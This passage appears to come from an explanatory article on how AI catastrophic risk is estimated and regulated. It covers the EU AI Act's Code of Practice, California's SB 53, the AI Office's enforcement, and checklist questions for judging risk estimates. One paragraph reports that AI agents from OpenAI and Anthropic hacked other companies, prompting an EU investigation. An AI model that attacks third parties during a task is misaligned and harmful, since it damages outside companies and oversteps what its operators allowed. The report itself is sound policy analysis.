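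Aviation regulators do set limits of this kind. Murray and colleagues cite an American rule that failures preventing an aircraft from flying and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers can support such a claim with tests of known components. An AI developer may do better to limit the harm directly. For example, if only 200 vetted customers can use a system, the developer knows that at most 200 customers could misuse it, although this limit fails if someone steals the system or a customer's login.

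### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including cyber attacks, biological and other weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, whose rules on these risks are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign the Code must model each systemic risk with "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", starting from scenarios they have developed (Measure 3.3), and estimate the risk's probability and severity (Measure 3.4).

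The chapter does not name a method that meets this standard, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art is. Established standards offer limited help because, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out, most AI standards were written for systems with narrow uses. Companies also choose an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail. They may express their estimates as probability distributions, like SaferAI's, or as labels such as "moderate".

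Each company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the main risks, it must define tiers based on what its models can do, and it may add risk estimates to them. It must include a safety margin for problems such as tests that failed to draw out a model's abilities, but the chapter does not specify how large. The company must also judge whether its overall systemic risk is acceptable, which is difficult if it has expressed the separate risks in words, because ratings such as "moderate" can't be added together.

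The chapter is more specific about keeping assessments current. Before releasing a model, a company must tell the EU's AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its argument for accepting the risk. It must also review its safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, for example after a serious near miss.

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risk and decide whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. They must publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not prescribe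 a way of estimating it.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material". Because the harm must come from a single incident, SaferAI's yearly totals aren't enough to judge whether a risk meets the definition. Two thousand ransomware attacks that cost $1 million each would do $2 billion of damage, but if each counts as a separate incident, none would come near the $1 billion threshold. A model of one destructive computer worm would be more relevant.

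European enforcement only began on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained powers to demand information, test models, require safeguards and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that the office still prefers to start with technical discussions and that most of the relevant companies have signed the Code. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to more than 30 companies and asked about security and copyright. These requests do little to settle what counts as good risk modelling.

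*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in October after their AI agents hacked other companies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. If the details become public, incidents like these could give assessors some of the evidence they lack.

For now, developers have a lot of freedom in applying the rules. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that OpenAI has explained how its safety work fits the Code. Anthropic's published risk reports give overall verdicts in words such as "very low", which the Code allows. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, objects that companies still partly define compliance by their own criteria. She proposes a public list of the choices behind a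 safety claim, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Companies would have to disclose these choices but could still make them freely.

### Questions to ask about an estimate

Someone who receives an estimate of AI risk can learn a lot from a few questions:

- What does the figure measure? It might be an average, a most likely value or the chance of exceeding some level of harm. Check which AI systems and which period it covers.
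- What did the assessors leave out? Look for a list of excluded scenarios and an allowance for unknown ones. Without that allowance, don't use the total to show that the risk is below a limit.
- What did they assume was independent? Ask them to recalculate the result with a plausible shared cause, such as attackers' skill or test scores that are all too low.
- Where did each number come from? Separate the records and trials from the judgements of experts and language models, and check whether the estimate of AI's effect has any direct evidence behind it.
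- Who has checked it? Find out whether the reviewers were independent, whether they saw the parts as well as the total, and what they changed.
- What would change the result most? Ask for the range of the most influential factor and the total at each end of it. If the decision would be different at the two ends, that factor needs better evidence first.
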